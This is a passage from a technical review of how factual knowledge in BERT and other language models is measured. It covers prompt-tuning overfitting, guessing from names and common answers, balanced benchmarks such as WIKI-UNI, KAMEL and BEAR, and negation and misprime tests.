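Prompt tuning had been based on the assumption that facts about one person reveal nothing about another. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues first tested this assumption without a language model. A program that always gave the most common answer in the tuning facts got 17.3 percent of the LAMA test right. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also counted which words in a subject's name went with which answers, got 24.6 percent. It learned that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. On questions about manufacturers, it got 62.0 percent right.

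They then tested whether a prompt can pick up the same regularities by running the prompt searches on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. This network holds no facts from pretraining, so whatever it gets right must come from the facts used to tune the prompt.

AutoPrompt got nothing right on the random network. OptiPrompt averaged 16.6 percent over the 41 relations, almost entirely by finding vectors that made the network give the most common answer every time. This got 72.3 percent of the questions about continents right, where the most common answer is Antarctica, and 60.1 percent of those about native languages, where it is French. When Zhong and colleagues trained all the random network's weights on the same facts, the average rose to 21.0 percent, so the facts contained further patterns that the prompts had not captured.

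AutoPrompt's zero doesn't show that its prompts are free of the problem, because finding useful tokens is much harder in a random network than in a trained one. On the real BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that produce the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. One of these prompts produces "midfielder", and another, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]", gives "bishop" as the position of every person in the test. LPAQA's readable prompts also favor common answers to some extent. Changing "has the position of [MASK]" to "has the position of a [MASK]" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, though only 27.3 percent of the people are bishops.

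BERT may have learned in pretraining many of the same facts that a random network can be tuned to predict, so it would be wrong simply to subtract 16.6 from 48.6. Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the test into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. They called a fact easy if at least one of three programs trained on the tuning facts got it right: the Naive Bayes classifier, the fully random network with all its weights trained, or a similarly trained BERT in which only the token vectors had started out random. The table gives P@1 in percent. AutoPrompt's figure is slightly lower than the original one because Zhong and colleagues retested the five-token prompts, probably with a slightly different vocabulary.

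| Prompts | Tuning facts per relation | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | none | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA, best single prompt | about 950 | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | up to 1,000 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | up to 1,000 | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 11.1 points over the hand-written templates on the whole test but only 2.4 on the hard facts. OptiPrompt gained 17.5 points overall and about half as much, 8.7, on the hard facts. AutoPrompt got none of the 555 hard questions about playing positions right.

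The remaining gain may not all come from knowledge that the templates had missed. BERT completes "Snowdon is located in [MASK]" with "Wales", which is true, but LAMA counts it as wrong because the relation is "continent" and the expected answer is "Europe". Tuning adapts the prompt to produce continents, and OptiPrompt's accuracy on the hard continent questions rises from 3.0 to 50.7 percent. Part of that increase is fair, since the template was a poor way to ask for a continent. But there are so few continents that a model that has only learned to name one will often be right by luck. For Snowdon, both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt produce "Antarctica". Zhong and colleagues also caution that some other method might predict the hard facts from the tuning data.

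The 33.0 percent is not a corrected estimate of BERT's knowledge either. An easy fact is one that could have been guessed, but BERT may also know it. The hand-written templates, which were not tuned on any facts, got 41.5 percent of the easy facts right, and some of those answers may well reflect knowledge.

### When the lower-bound argument holds

The lower-bound argument requires BERT to be the only source of the right answers. A template meets this condition if its writer didn't look at the answers. BERT's predictions may still be guesses, but they come only from associations it formed in pretraining, so the score is a lower bound on the answers that pretraining makes available.

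A tuned prompt's score includes both answers that BERT recalls and answers that the prompt has learned to favour, so it can exceed what BERT would get right by itself. The lower-bound argument then fails, and a higher score is not necessarily a better estimate of what BERT knows. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* shows that this happens in practice with a random network, whose score of 16.6 percent cannot reasonably be called a lower bound on its knowledge.

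The more the search can learn, the worse the argument fails. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token strings, far more than a search needs to single out one of a few hundred answers. OptiPrompt's five vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation. LPAQA has much less room to learn because it picks the best of 40 mostly readable sentences, and its prompts do produce the most common answer less often. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) attributes the gains from tuning either to prompts that resemble the pretraining text more closely or to overfitting the distribution of facts. Both raise P@1, but only overfitting would invalidate the lower bound. Later test sets with evenly spread answers remove the easiest form of overfitting.

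The random network also helps in comparing models. On a slightly smaller test, OptiPrompt scored 50.8 percent with BERT-base and 52.7 percent with BERT-large. The larger model's advantage does not seem to come from being better at learning the tuning facts, since a random network of its size scored 19.3 percent, slightly less than the 19.9 percent of the smaller one. Zhong and colleagues tentatively infer that BERT-large stores one or two percent more of the facts than BERT-base.

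### Training the model instead of the prompt

If known facts are available, one can train BERT itself on them. Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021) did this in *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning* and called the resulting model BERTriple. They put each fact into LAMA's template, masked the object and continued BERT's ordinary training on these sentences, using all 41 relations together. With the same facts as AutoPrompt, up to 1,000 per relation, BERTriple scored 48.4 percent, almost the same as OptiPrompt. Training took about 45 minutes on one graphics card.

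Training on about 50 facts per relation gave roughly 44 percent accuracy, better than AutoPrompt. With only ten, accuracy fell to about 24 percent, below the original BERT's. Fichtel and colleagues think ten facts are enough to shift the weights but too few to represent the data well.

Fichtel and colleagues also used bare strings such as "Albert Einstein place of birth [MASK]", on which the original BERT gets 6.4 percent. After training on such strings, the model did as well as with proper sentences, so the wording of the prompt no longer mattered. They suggest that training adapts BERT to short factual queries and lets it use knowledge already stored in its weights.

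Another of their experiments casts doubt on this explanation. They trained 41 further versions, each without the facts of one relation, and tested each version on the relation it had missed. The average score was about 30.5 percent, slightly below the original BERT's 31.1. If BERT had learned to handle short factual queries in general, much of the improvement should have remained. A few relations did benefit, such as "subclass of", which rose from 30.7 to 48.2 percent. But on continents, BERTriple got 80.4 percent when its training included that relation's facts and 3.6 percent when it didn't. The overall gain therefore depends on examples of the same relation, which show the model what kind of answer to give and which answers are common.

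Very different models also ended up with similar scores. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, went from 4.7 to 45.6 percent, and RoBERTa from 24.7 to 48.6. Perhaps DistilBERT held a great deal of knowledge that the templates had failed to draw out, or perhaps much of the final score came from the training facts that all the models shared. Most of the score still depends on pretraining, though. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, fine-tuning brought the pretrained BERT to 51.9 percent and a random network to only 19.8.

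### Knowledge that the answers do not show

The search for better prompts rests on the idea that a model can hold facts it fails to produce, and more carefully designed studies now provide evidence for this. They tested generative models, which write their answers from left to right, so the figures may not apply to BERT. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied three such models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. They asked roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each, adding the expected answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

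Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by ranking. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a linear classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's hidden state, which is the vector the model computes after reading the question and the answer. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than any external score does.

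In one example, they asked Gemma who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking by probability put three of the eight pairs in the right order, while the probe got all eight right.

Across the study, K was on average 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such missing answers limit the probe's practical benefit. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2 percent of the time, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7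 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the missing correct answers had been added to the samples.

A probe learns from labelled answers, so it raises the same suspicion as a tuned prompt. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on about 2,000 other questions from the same four relations, which they chose partly because the answers are hard to guess. The correct answers in its training data were ones the model had given as its first choice. A probe that had only learned to favour probable answers would therefore give a low rank to an answer that was never sampled, so the 9 percent result is hard to explain that way.

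*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared the hidden states behind true and false answers. It found that these states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, and that false answers based on strong learned associations have hidden states much like those of true answers. A high probe score may therefore sometimes indicate a familiar association rather than a fact.

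In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 generative models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue, without using probes. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The hint gives away part of the answer, as a tuned prompt can. To separate what the hint added from information already stored in the model, they compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they could distinguish correct first tokens from wrong ones. But when the researchers searched over possible first characters without using the correct answer, accuracy barely improved, because the models favored their own wrong beginnings.

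Reasoning before answering can help a model recall a fact without such a hint. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, models that wrote out intermediate steps recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. BERT cannot do this with an ordinary cloze prompt because it fills the blank in a single pass.

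## Knowledge or educated guessing: what the fact scores were made of

Even with a prompt that nobody tuned, a model can score points by guessing. BERT may have learned from its training text which cities and languages come up most often, and which names tend to go with them. Someone who has never heard of Giulia Rossi can still guess that she speaks Italian. From 2019 onwards, researchers tried to measure how much of BERT's LAMA score came from guesses like this, and some wrote new tests on which guessing would help less.

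### What a skewed test rewards

Suppose a test asks where 100 people were born, and the answers come from ten cities. Forty of the people were born in London and the other sixty in the remaining nine cities. A model that has learned that London is a common birthplace, but has learned nothing about these people, answers "London" every time and scores 40 percent. On a second test, with ten people from each city, the same model scores 10 percent, the score expected from picking a city at random.

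It is harder to interpret the score of a model that has some knowledge and guesses the rest. If it knows a share k of the birthplaces, and its guesses are right for a share g of the others, then

score = k + (1 − k) · g

Suppose a model has learned 20 percent of the birthplaces in every city and answers "London" for all the others. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52 percent on the first test and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28 percent on the second. The balanced test's score is much closer to the true 20 percent, though still a little too high.

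### Names that give the answer away

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed in *E-BERT* that BERT's answers about people often fit the person's name better than the facts. In their example of five French-speaking actors, BERT-base gave French as the native language of Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. The answer for Marais is correct, but the other four answers make it weak evidence that BERT had learned anything about him.

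To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues deleted the LAMA questions with helpful names and called the remainder LAMA-UHN, for "UnHelpful Names". They used two filters:

1. The string filter deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]". This removed 12 percent of all questions, including 81 percent of those about manufacturers.
2. The name filter applies to questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. For each part of a person's name, BERT completes the sentence "[X] is a common name in the following language: [MASK]", with "city" or "country" in place of "language" where the question requires it. If the right answer is among the top three words for any part of the name, the question goes. This removed 58 percent of the questions about native languages and 56 percent of those about nationality.

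On the Google-RE and T-REx facts together, BERT-base fell from 29.2 percent to 22.3 after the string filter and to 20.2 after both filters. BERT-large fell from 30.6 to 24.6 and then to 23.0. Most of the drop therefore came from removing questions that contained their own answer, and the rest from removing those with subtler clues in people's names.

Another experiment in the same paper makes it unlikely that the deleted questions were easier for reasons unrelated to names. Poerner and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the prompt with a single vector, which a separate program had computed from the text and links of Wikipedia. The vector represents the person or thing but not the spelling of its name. With these vectors, BERT-base scored 29.1 percent on the full test and 28.2 on LAMA-UHN. If the deleted questions had been easy in general, the score should have dropped much more without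 them. The 28.2 percent doesn't measure BERT's own knowledge, though, because the vectors add information of their own.

The LAMA-UHN score isn't a corrected score for the whole test either, because the filters delete a question whenever the name suggests the answer, and BERT may have learned some of those facts as well.

Left-to-right models also guess from names. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, prompted GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 with sentences about invented people, whose names came from a name generator. No model can know where such a person was born. Yet for GPT-2 XL they collected 8,352 prompt-answer pairs in which a clue in the name or the prompt pointed to the answer and the model ranked that answer in its top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. A model can therefore give the same answer to several wordings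 without knowing the fact. Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly, and found that 510 of these answers probably rested on such clues.

Saynova and colleagues then looked for differences inside the models. They disrupted the network's processing of the subject and restored one part at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. The middle layers were important for facts the model had probably memorized, while the late layers at the last word of the prompt were critical for guesses. This suggests that recalling and guessing are at least partly different processes, even when they produce the same word.

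### The same predictions on a balanced test

To study guessing from common answers, Cao and colleagues built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as the T-REx part of LAMA but an even spread of answers. For each relation, they sampled up to 50,000 facts with one-token answers from Wikidata and counted how often each answer occurred. They dropped every answer that occurred less often than the median and cut the rest down to the median. If the median for birthplaces were 20, every city in the test would be the birthplace of exactly 20 people. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA.

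On average, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48.0 percent of its questions in LAMA but only 7.8 percent in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's five most frequent predictions, however, covered nearly as large a share of the questions in WIKI-UNI (52.2 percent) as in LAMA (57.9 percent). Its accuracy fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on WIKI-UNI. In more than half of the relations, the frequencies of its predicted words on the two tests had a correlation above 0.8.

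Cao and colleagues masked the subject in each prompt and measured the probability BERT gave each word. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with how often BERT predicted each word on WIKI-UNI when it could see the subject. The researchers conclude that the prompt dominates the predictions and that BERT is doing "guided guessing", in which the subject has only a moderate influence.

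"Dominates" seems too strong. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36 percent of the variance, and it compares totals for a whole relation rather than answers to individual questions. The model in the invented example would also show a high correlation, because it answers "London" for every fact it hasn't learned, but it has still learned a fifth of the facts. The 16.5 percent score on WIKI-UNI is about ten times the 1.7 percent that a program would get by always giving the same answer, so the subject must make a considerable difference. Some of that difference may come from names that hint at the answers, which balancing the answers doesn't remove.

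The 14-point drop comes from balanced answers and, probably, from more obscure facts. The Wikipedia text in BERT's training data probably covered most of LAMA's T-REx facts, but Cao and colleagues drew WIKI-UNI from all of Wikidata, which includes many facts that may not have been in the training data.

Their study also supports the suspicion that tuned prompts fit the test. Sets of prompts scored higher when the model's predictions with the subject hidden were closer to the distribution of answers in LAMA. For the relation "work location", replacing "[X] used to work in [MASK]" with "[X] was born in [MASK]" raised accuracy from 11.0 to 40.3 percent. The second prompt is about a different fact, but it makes BERT predict the cities that are common answers in the test.

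### Adding example facts or a passage

In the experiments so far, the model got only the prompt and the subject. Cao and colleagues also tested two kinds of added context that other researchers had found to raise scores. The first is solved examples of the same relation, placed before the prompt, as in "Obama was born in Hawaii. Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]." The second is a passage about the subject, as in "Jobs was from California. Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]." The table gives P@1 in percent. The two models have different vocabularies, so their test sets differ slightly.

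| Test and input | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| WIKI-UNI, prompt alone | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| LAMA, prompt alone | 30.4 | 23.7 |
| LAMA, ten example facts | 36.2 | 29.8 |
| LAMA, retrieved passage | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| LAMA, retrieved passage with the answer masked | 35.7 | 24.4 |

For the examples, they picked ten random facts per question, none of which contained the right answer. Adding the examples corrected 11.8 percent of BERT-large's answers and spoiled 5.9 percent. To find out why the examples helped, they sorted the possible answers by type, such as city, religion or musical instrument. Where accuracy had risen by more than ten points, most of the newly correct answers replaced a word of the wrong type. Accuracy on citizenship rose by 43 points, one of the largest gains. The hand-written template for citizenship is "[X] is [MASK] citizen", which suits "Japanese" better than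 the expected "Japan", but the examples show that the answer should be the name of a country.

They also ranked the right answer only against other words of its type. With the examples, its rank improved for 33.1 percent of the questions, stayed the same for 35.5 percent and got worse for 31.5 percent, so the examples barely helped BERT choose between one city and another. They hurt performance on some relations. RoBERTa-large lost 50 points on manufacturers, although nearly all of its new wrong answers were still businesses. The overall gain is real, because a model that now produces a country can use whatever it knows about the person's country. But the gain comes from making clear what type of answer is expected, much as a better template would.

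Cao and colleagues found the passages with the retrieval part of DrQA, the question-answering system from the LAMA comparison, taking the first paragraph of each document it returned. The paragraph contained the answer in 45 percent of cases, and BERT-large's accuracy on these questions rose from 34.8 to 64.1 percent. On the others it fell slightly, from 25.4 to 23.3 percent. The entire gain therefore came from passages that contained the answer. The gain shows that BERT is useful for extracting answers from documents, but it isn't evidence that the model had stored the facts.

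When Cao and colleagues masked the answer wherever it occurred in the passage, BERT-large kept about half of the gain. They then tested whether the model could restore the masked answer from the rest of the passage. Where it could, its accuracy on the original question rose from 39.6 to 60.8 percent, and where it couldn't, from 28.8 to 35.8. They call this implicit leakage of the answer. That description may fit when the remaining text practically gives the answer away, but a passage can also help by making clear who the subject is, and BERT may then supply the missing word from memory. The effect is much weaker in RoBERTa-large, which gained less than one point overall from passages with the answer masked.

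### How much the prompt alone contributes

If BERT were merely repeating each prompt's favourite answer, that answer alone should score nearly as well as BERT does. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, tested this. They restricted the candidates to words of the right type, so their scores are higher than those of Cao and colleagues. For each prompt, they masked the subject, noted the most probable answer and gave that answer to every question in the relation. With BERT-base, this got the following shares of questions right, in percent:

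| Prompts | LAMA, favourite answer only | LAMA, normal use | WIKI-UNI, favourite answer only | WIKI-UNI, normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 5.2 | 37.1 | 1.1 | 20.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 16.5 | 49.4 | 1.7 | 23.1 |

With the hand-written prompts, the favourite answer accounts for little of the score. If BERT-base gave that answer for every fact it hadn't learned, then by the formula from the invented example it would have learned roughly 34 percent of the LAMA facts (g = 0.052) and 19 percent of the WIKI-UNI facts (g = 0.011). The difference between the tests would still be large, and the rest of it must come from guesses that vary with the subject, such as those based on names, or from facts in WIKI-UNI that are harder to learn.

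Results from Llama 2 give some support to the second explanation. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 51.9 percent on LAMA and 27.5 percent on WIKI-UNI, losing nearly half its score, as BERT-base did. A model with far more factual knowledge than BERT-base should depend less on guessing and lose a smaller share, unless many WIKI-UNI facts are obscure even for such a model.

Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the prompt's influence. They computed the vector h at the blank twice, once with the subject in the prompt and once with a mask in its place, and subtracted the second from the first:

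h′ = h(subject) − h(mask)

The word-prediction head then scored the candidate words from h′ instead of h. With the hand-written prompts, BERT-base fell from 37.1 to 32.4 percent on LAMA but rose from 20.0 to 24.2 on WIKI-UNI. The prompt's preference for certain answers had inflated BERT's score on LAMA, where the answers are skewed, and displaced correct answers on WIKI-UNI, where they are balanced. For example, when asked what position Vladislav Tretiak plays, BERT had answered "midfielder", but after the subtraction it correctly answered "goaltender".

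The same correction almost closed the gap between hand-written and tuned prompts. OptiPrompt's lead shrank from more than 12 points to 1.7 on LAMA, and from 3.1 points to 1.5 on WIKI-UNI. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) reports a larger gain on WIKI-UNI from tuning. BERT-base scored 14.8 percent with hand-written prompts and about 22 percent with two methods that, like OptiPrompt, tune vectors instead of words. Favouring common answers can't explain a gain of that size on a balanced test. Much of it may come from producing the right type of word, because the gain was much smaller when Xu and colleagues allowed only words of the right type.

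Cao and colleagues concluded that masked models are not reliable knowledge bases, while Xu and colleagues later concluded that language models have the potential to become knowledge bases. The measurements are consistent with both conclusions. A model that gets a quarter of the balanced questions right, choosing among all words of the right type, has probably learned many facts, but it is wrong too often for anyone to rely on it for a particular one.

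### New tests: KAMEL and BEAR

Other researchers responded by replacing LAMA. Kalo and Fichtel's KAMEL is much broader, with 234 relations and 200 test questions for each, 46,800 in all. Answers can be any length and can include numbers. Alternative names count, so both "United States" and "USA" are correct. A question can have up to ten right answers, and the F1 score penalizes both wrong and missing answers. Like Poerner and colleagues, Kalo and Fichtel removed most questions whose answer is part of the subject's name.

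KAMEL requires a model to generate its answers from a prompt containing a few solved examples, so Kalo and Fichtel tested only left-to-right models. The best, the 13-billion-parameter OPT-13b, reached an F1 of 17.6 percent with ten examples. On the 40 relations that KAMEL shares with LAMA, it scored 52.9 percent on LAMA and 24.0 percent on KAMEL.

This gap doesn't measure guessing alone, because many of KAMEL's facts are obscure. OPT-13b got none of the questions about shared borders right, most of which concern small municipalities. Its guesses at people's years of birth were off by 59 years on average. KAMEL is also still skewed, because Kalo and Fichtel sampled the facts at random. OPT-13b scored 93 percent on animal breeds because most of the animals are racehorses and nearly all of those are Thoroughbreds. A program that always gives the most frequent answer scores 9.7 percent overall,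 more than half of OPT-13b's score.

Wiland and colleagues built BEAR from KAMEL's relations, after removing about two thirds of them. They dropped relations whose facts change over time, such as where a person lives, and those for which Wikidata's lists of answers are often incomplete, such as what an object is made of. Each remaining question has one right answer, and within a relation every answer is correct equally often. They also removed subjects whose names resemble the answer. They favoured well-known people and things so that a model trained on text other than Wikipedia could have learned about them.

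The standard version of the test has 7,731 facts covering 60 relations. In 46 of these relations, several subjects share an answer and there are at most 25 answers to choose from. In the other 14, each answer belongs to a single subject and there are 60 answers to choose from. A larger version has 40,916 facts covering 78 relations. *LM-PUB-QUIZ* (2024) describes the software for running the test and a public leaderboard.

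BEAR can test both masked and left-to-right models because they score whole sentences instead of filling a blank. The table gives percentage accuracies from Kissling and colleagues, averaged over several wordings of each question. Random choice gets 4.7 percent.

| Family | Type | 109 to 149 million parameters | 330 to 400 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | masked | 18.1 | 19.3 |
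| RoBERTa (2019) | masked | 16.0 | 21.1 |
| ModernBERT (2024) | masked | 16.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | left-to-right | 12.8 | 18.4 |
| OPT (2022) | left-to-right | 15.6 | 19.0 |

At equal size, the masked models score slightly higher. Wiland and colleagues found the same with the older models and suggest that using the words on both sides of a blank may help a model learn facts. However, the families also differ in their training text. Among the masked models, six years of development made little difference. ModernBERT-large scores less than three points higher than BERT-large, and the smaller ModernBERT scores lower than the smaller BERT.

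Size matters much more. Gemma, a left-to-right model with seven billion parameters, scored 62.4 percent in the same study. The largest masked model in the comparison, a multilingual one, had only 561 million parameters and scored 13.5 percent. BERT's low score is therefore weak evidence against masked training, since left-to-right models of BERT's size do no better.

To check whether the new scoring method made BEAR hard, Wiland and colleagues applied it to LAMA's questions for the relations that the two tests share. The models did better on LAMA's questions, so BEAR's difficulty must come from its choice of facts and answers. The models' scores also differed more on LAMA, perhaps because LAMA favours models trained on Wikipedia, such as BERT.

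BEAR doesn't rule out every kind of guess. Its filter for revealing names compares spellings, so it catches "Apple Watch" and "Apple", but not an Italian-sounding name and Italy. A model could therefore score above 4.7 percent by guessing from people's names, without knowing anyone in the test. The 14 relations in which no two subjects share an answer give somewhat better evidence of knowledge, because a model can't gain by favouring a common answer. BERT-large answered 16.6 percent of the questions in these relations correctly, about ten times the 1.7 percent expected by chance.

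A more direct way to tell a learned fact from a guess is to train a model without it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this for BEAR facts with small left-to-right models of the GPT-2 type. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contain the fact. They count the fact as learned from those sentences only if the first model ranks the true statement highest and the second doesn't. If both get it right, the second model must have found the answer some other way. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled some facts without any text where the subject and the answer occurred together. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to a preference for certain answers and to what the models had learned from related facts.

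## Negation, distracting words and paraphrase: does the answer follow the meaning of the question?

WIKI-UNI and BEAR test a model on different facts. Other tests keep the fact and change the sentence. If BERT completes "Birds can [MASK]" with "fly" because it has learned something about birds, then adding "not" should change its answer, but putting a stray word in front of the sentence or rewording it should not. From 2019 onwards, several groups ran such tests on masked models, and BERT often failed.

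### Adding "not"

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted a negation by hand into LAMA's templates and questions. From ConceptNet, they used only the sentences that were easy to negate. The full set has 42,867 negated sentences. In a separate experiment, they kept the sentence positive but put a wrong answer and a question mark in front of it, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]." The table shows some of BERT-large's highest-ranked words, with probabilities converted from the logarithms in the paper.

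| Sentence | Unchanged | With "not" | With a misleading word in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds can [MASK]. | fly 0.61 | fly 0.74 | "Talk?": talk 0.82, fly 0.08 |
| A beagle is a type of [MASK]. | dog 0.90 | dog 0.82 | "Pigeon?": dog 0.27, pigeon 0.25 |
| Platonism is named after [MASK]. | Plato 0.22 | Plato 0.79 | "Cicero?": Cicero 0.10, Plato 0.03 |
| Lexus is owned by [MASK]. | Toyota 0.25 | Ferrari 0.37 | "Microsoft?": Microsoft 0.30, Toyota 0.07 |
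| Quran is a [MASK] text. | religious 0.37 | religious 0.33 | "Secular?": religious 0.22, secular 0.05 |

On T-REx, BERT-large gave the same first answer with and without "not" for 23 percent of the facts in one-to-one relations, 45 percent in many-to-one relations and 54 percent in many-to-many relations. The share was 42 percent for the SQuAD questions and 31 percent for ConceptNet. It was almost zero for birth dates, but the predictions there were often nonsensical, probably because people rarely write that somebody was not born in a certain year.

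These percentages are not error rates, because a repeated answer can be correct. BERT-large wrongly names IBM as the developer of the JDK, so if it also completed "JDK is not developed by [MASK]" with "IBM", the sentence would be true. A better measure is how often the model completes a negated sentence with the word that is correct without the negation. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, report this for both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. BERT-large ranked that word first in 30.0 percent of the ordinary T-REx sentences and 24.9 percent of the negated ones. On the SQuAD questions the figures were 15.7 and 15.8 percent, so "not" made almost no difference.

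RoBERTa-large completes only 15.5 percent of the ordinary T-REx sentences correctly, so it has fewer correct answers to repeat when the sentences are negated. This helps explain why it seems to do better on the negated sentences, where it ranks the forbidden word first in only 14.3 percent of cases.

Kassner and Schütze also compared the ranking of the whole vocabulary with and without "not". For BERT-large, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.89 in six of their eight groups of facts. To check whether any two similar prompts would correlate this highly, they replaced the subject instead, for example Einstein with Newton. In most groups, this changed the ranking more than adding "not" did. But BERT handled a few patterns sensibly. After "The capital of [X] is not", it predicted words such as "listed" and "known", which make a more natural sentence than the name of a city would.

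### Robins, birds and trees

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, used sentences from a 1983 experiment on people by Fischler and colleagues. The test checks whether BERT gives a higher probability to "bird" or to "tree" after "A robin is a" and after "A robin is not a". Both sizes of BERT preferred the true completion in 100 percent of the affirmative cases and 0 percent of the negated ones.

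The test has only 72 sentences, made from 18 nouns with two beginnings and two endings each, so each of those percentages is based on 18 comparisons. The result is uniform, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but all the sentences have the same form and concern only what category something belongs to.

Ettinger added 16 items from a later experiment, some of which were natural sentences that people might plausibly say. One is "Most smokers find that quitting is very [MASK]", with "difficult" and "easy" as the choices, and the negated version has "isn't". On the natural items, BERT-large ranked the true word higher in 75 percent of the positive sentences and 100 percent of the negative ones. On less natural items, such as whether vitamins are "not very good" or "not very bad", it again scored 0 percent on the negative sentences. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more frequent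 in the training text. BERT-large's free predictions support this, since its top two words for the positive sentence about quitting were "difficult" and "easy".

In people, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word reflects how well the word fits what came before. Fischler and colleagues found that this response also favoured "bird" after "A robin is not a". People evidently then work out that the sentence is false, but BERT predicts the blank without any later step.

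### A fairer test of negation

"A robin is not a [MASK]" has thousands of good answers and none stands out, whereas "A robin is a [MASK]" has only a few. BERT may also associate robins with birds so strongly that this overrides whatever it has learned about "not". *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024) therefore improves on an earlier test by Gubelmann and Handschuh to provide one that requires no knowledge of the world. A typical item is "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [MASK]."

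For each model, Kletz and colleagues kept only combinations of name, job and verb for which the model repeated the verb, here "smoke". They then negated one of the sentences, which rules the verb out. As controls, they also tried negating both sentences and adding "very" instead of a negation, both of which leave the verb acceptable. The table gives the percentage of items in which each model stopped repeating the verb.

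| Change | Should the model drop the verb? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like to" | yes | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| "isn't happy to" | yes | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| both | no | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "very happy to" | no | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

In the controls, adding "very" had almost the same effect on BERT-large as adding a negation, so its 44.7 percent probably reflects a reaction to the extra word rather than partial success with negation. BERT-base changed its answer far more often for "very" than for a negation.

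RoBERTa-large is the only one of the four that roughly behaves as it should. In a further check, Kletz and colleagues replaced the pronoun with a name. When both sentences named the same person, negating the first made RoBERTa-large drop the verb in 64.1 percent of cases. When they named different people, making the negation irrelevant, the figure was 2 to 11 percent. RoBERTa-base dropped the verb in only 12.6 percent of the same-name cases. Even RoBERTa-large still predicted the forbidden verb in 17 to 35 percent of the items in the main test, and it reacted too often when both sentences were negative.

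### A misleading word in front

Kassner and Schütze call "Talk" in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]" a misprime, after priming, the psychological effect in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its precision starts at 100 percent. They varied how plausible the misprime was as an answer. For "Munich is located in [MASK]", it could be a random word ("Dinosaurs?"), the right answer to another question about the same relation ("Somalia?"), or a word that BERT-large had ranked high for this question ("Prussia?"). The table shows how many points precision fell.

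| Facts | Number | Random word | Answer to another question | BERT's own high-ranked wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
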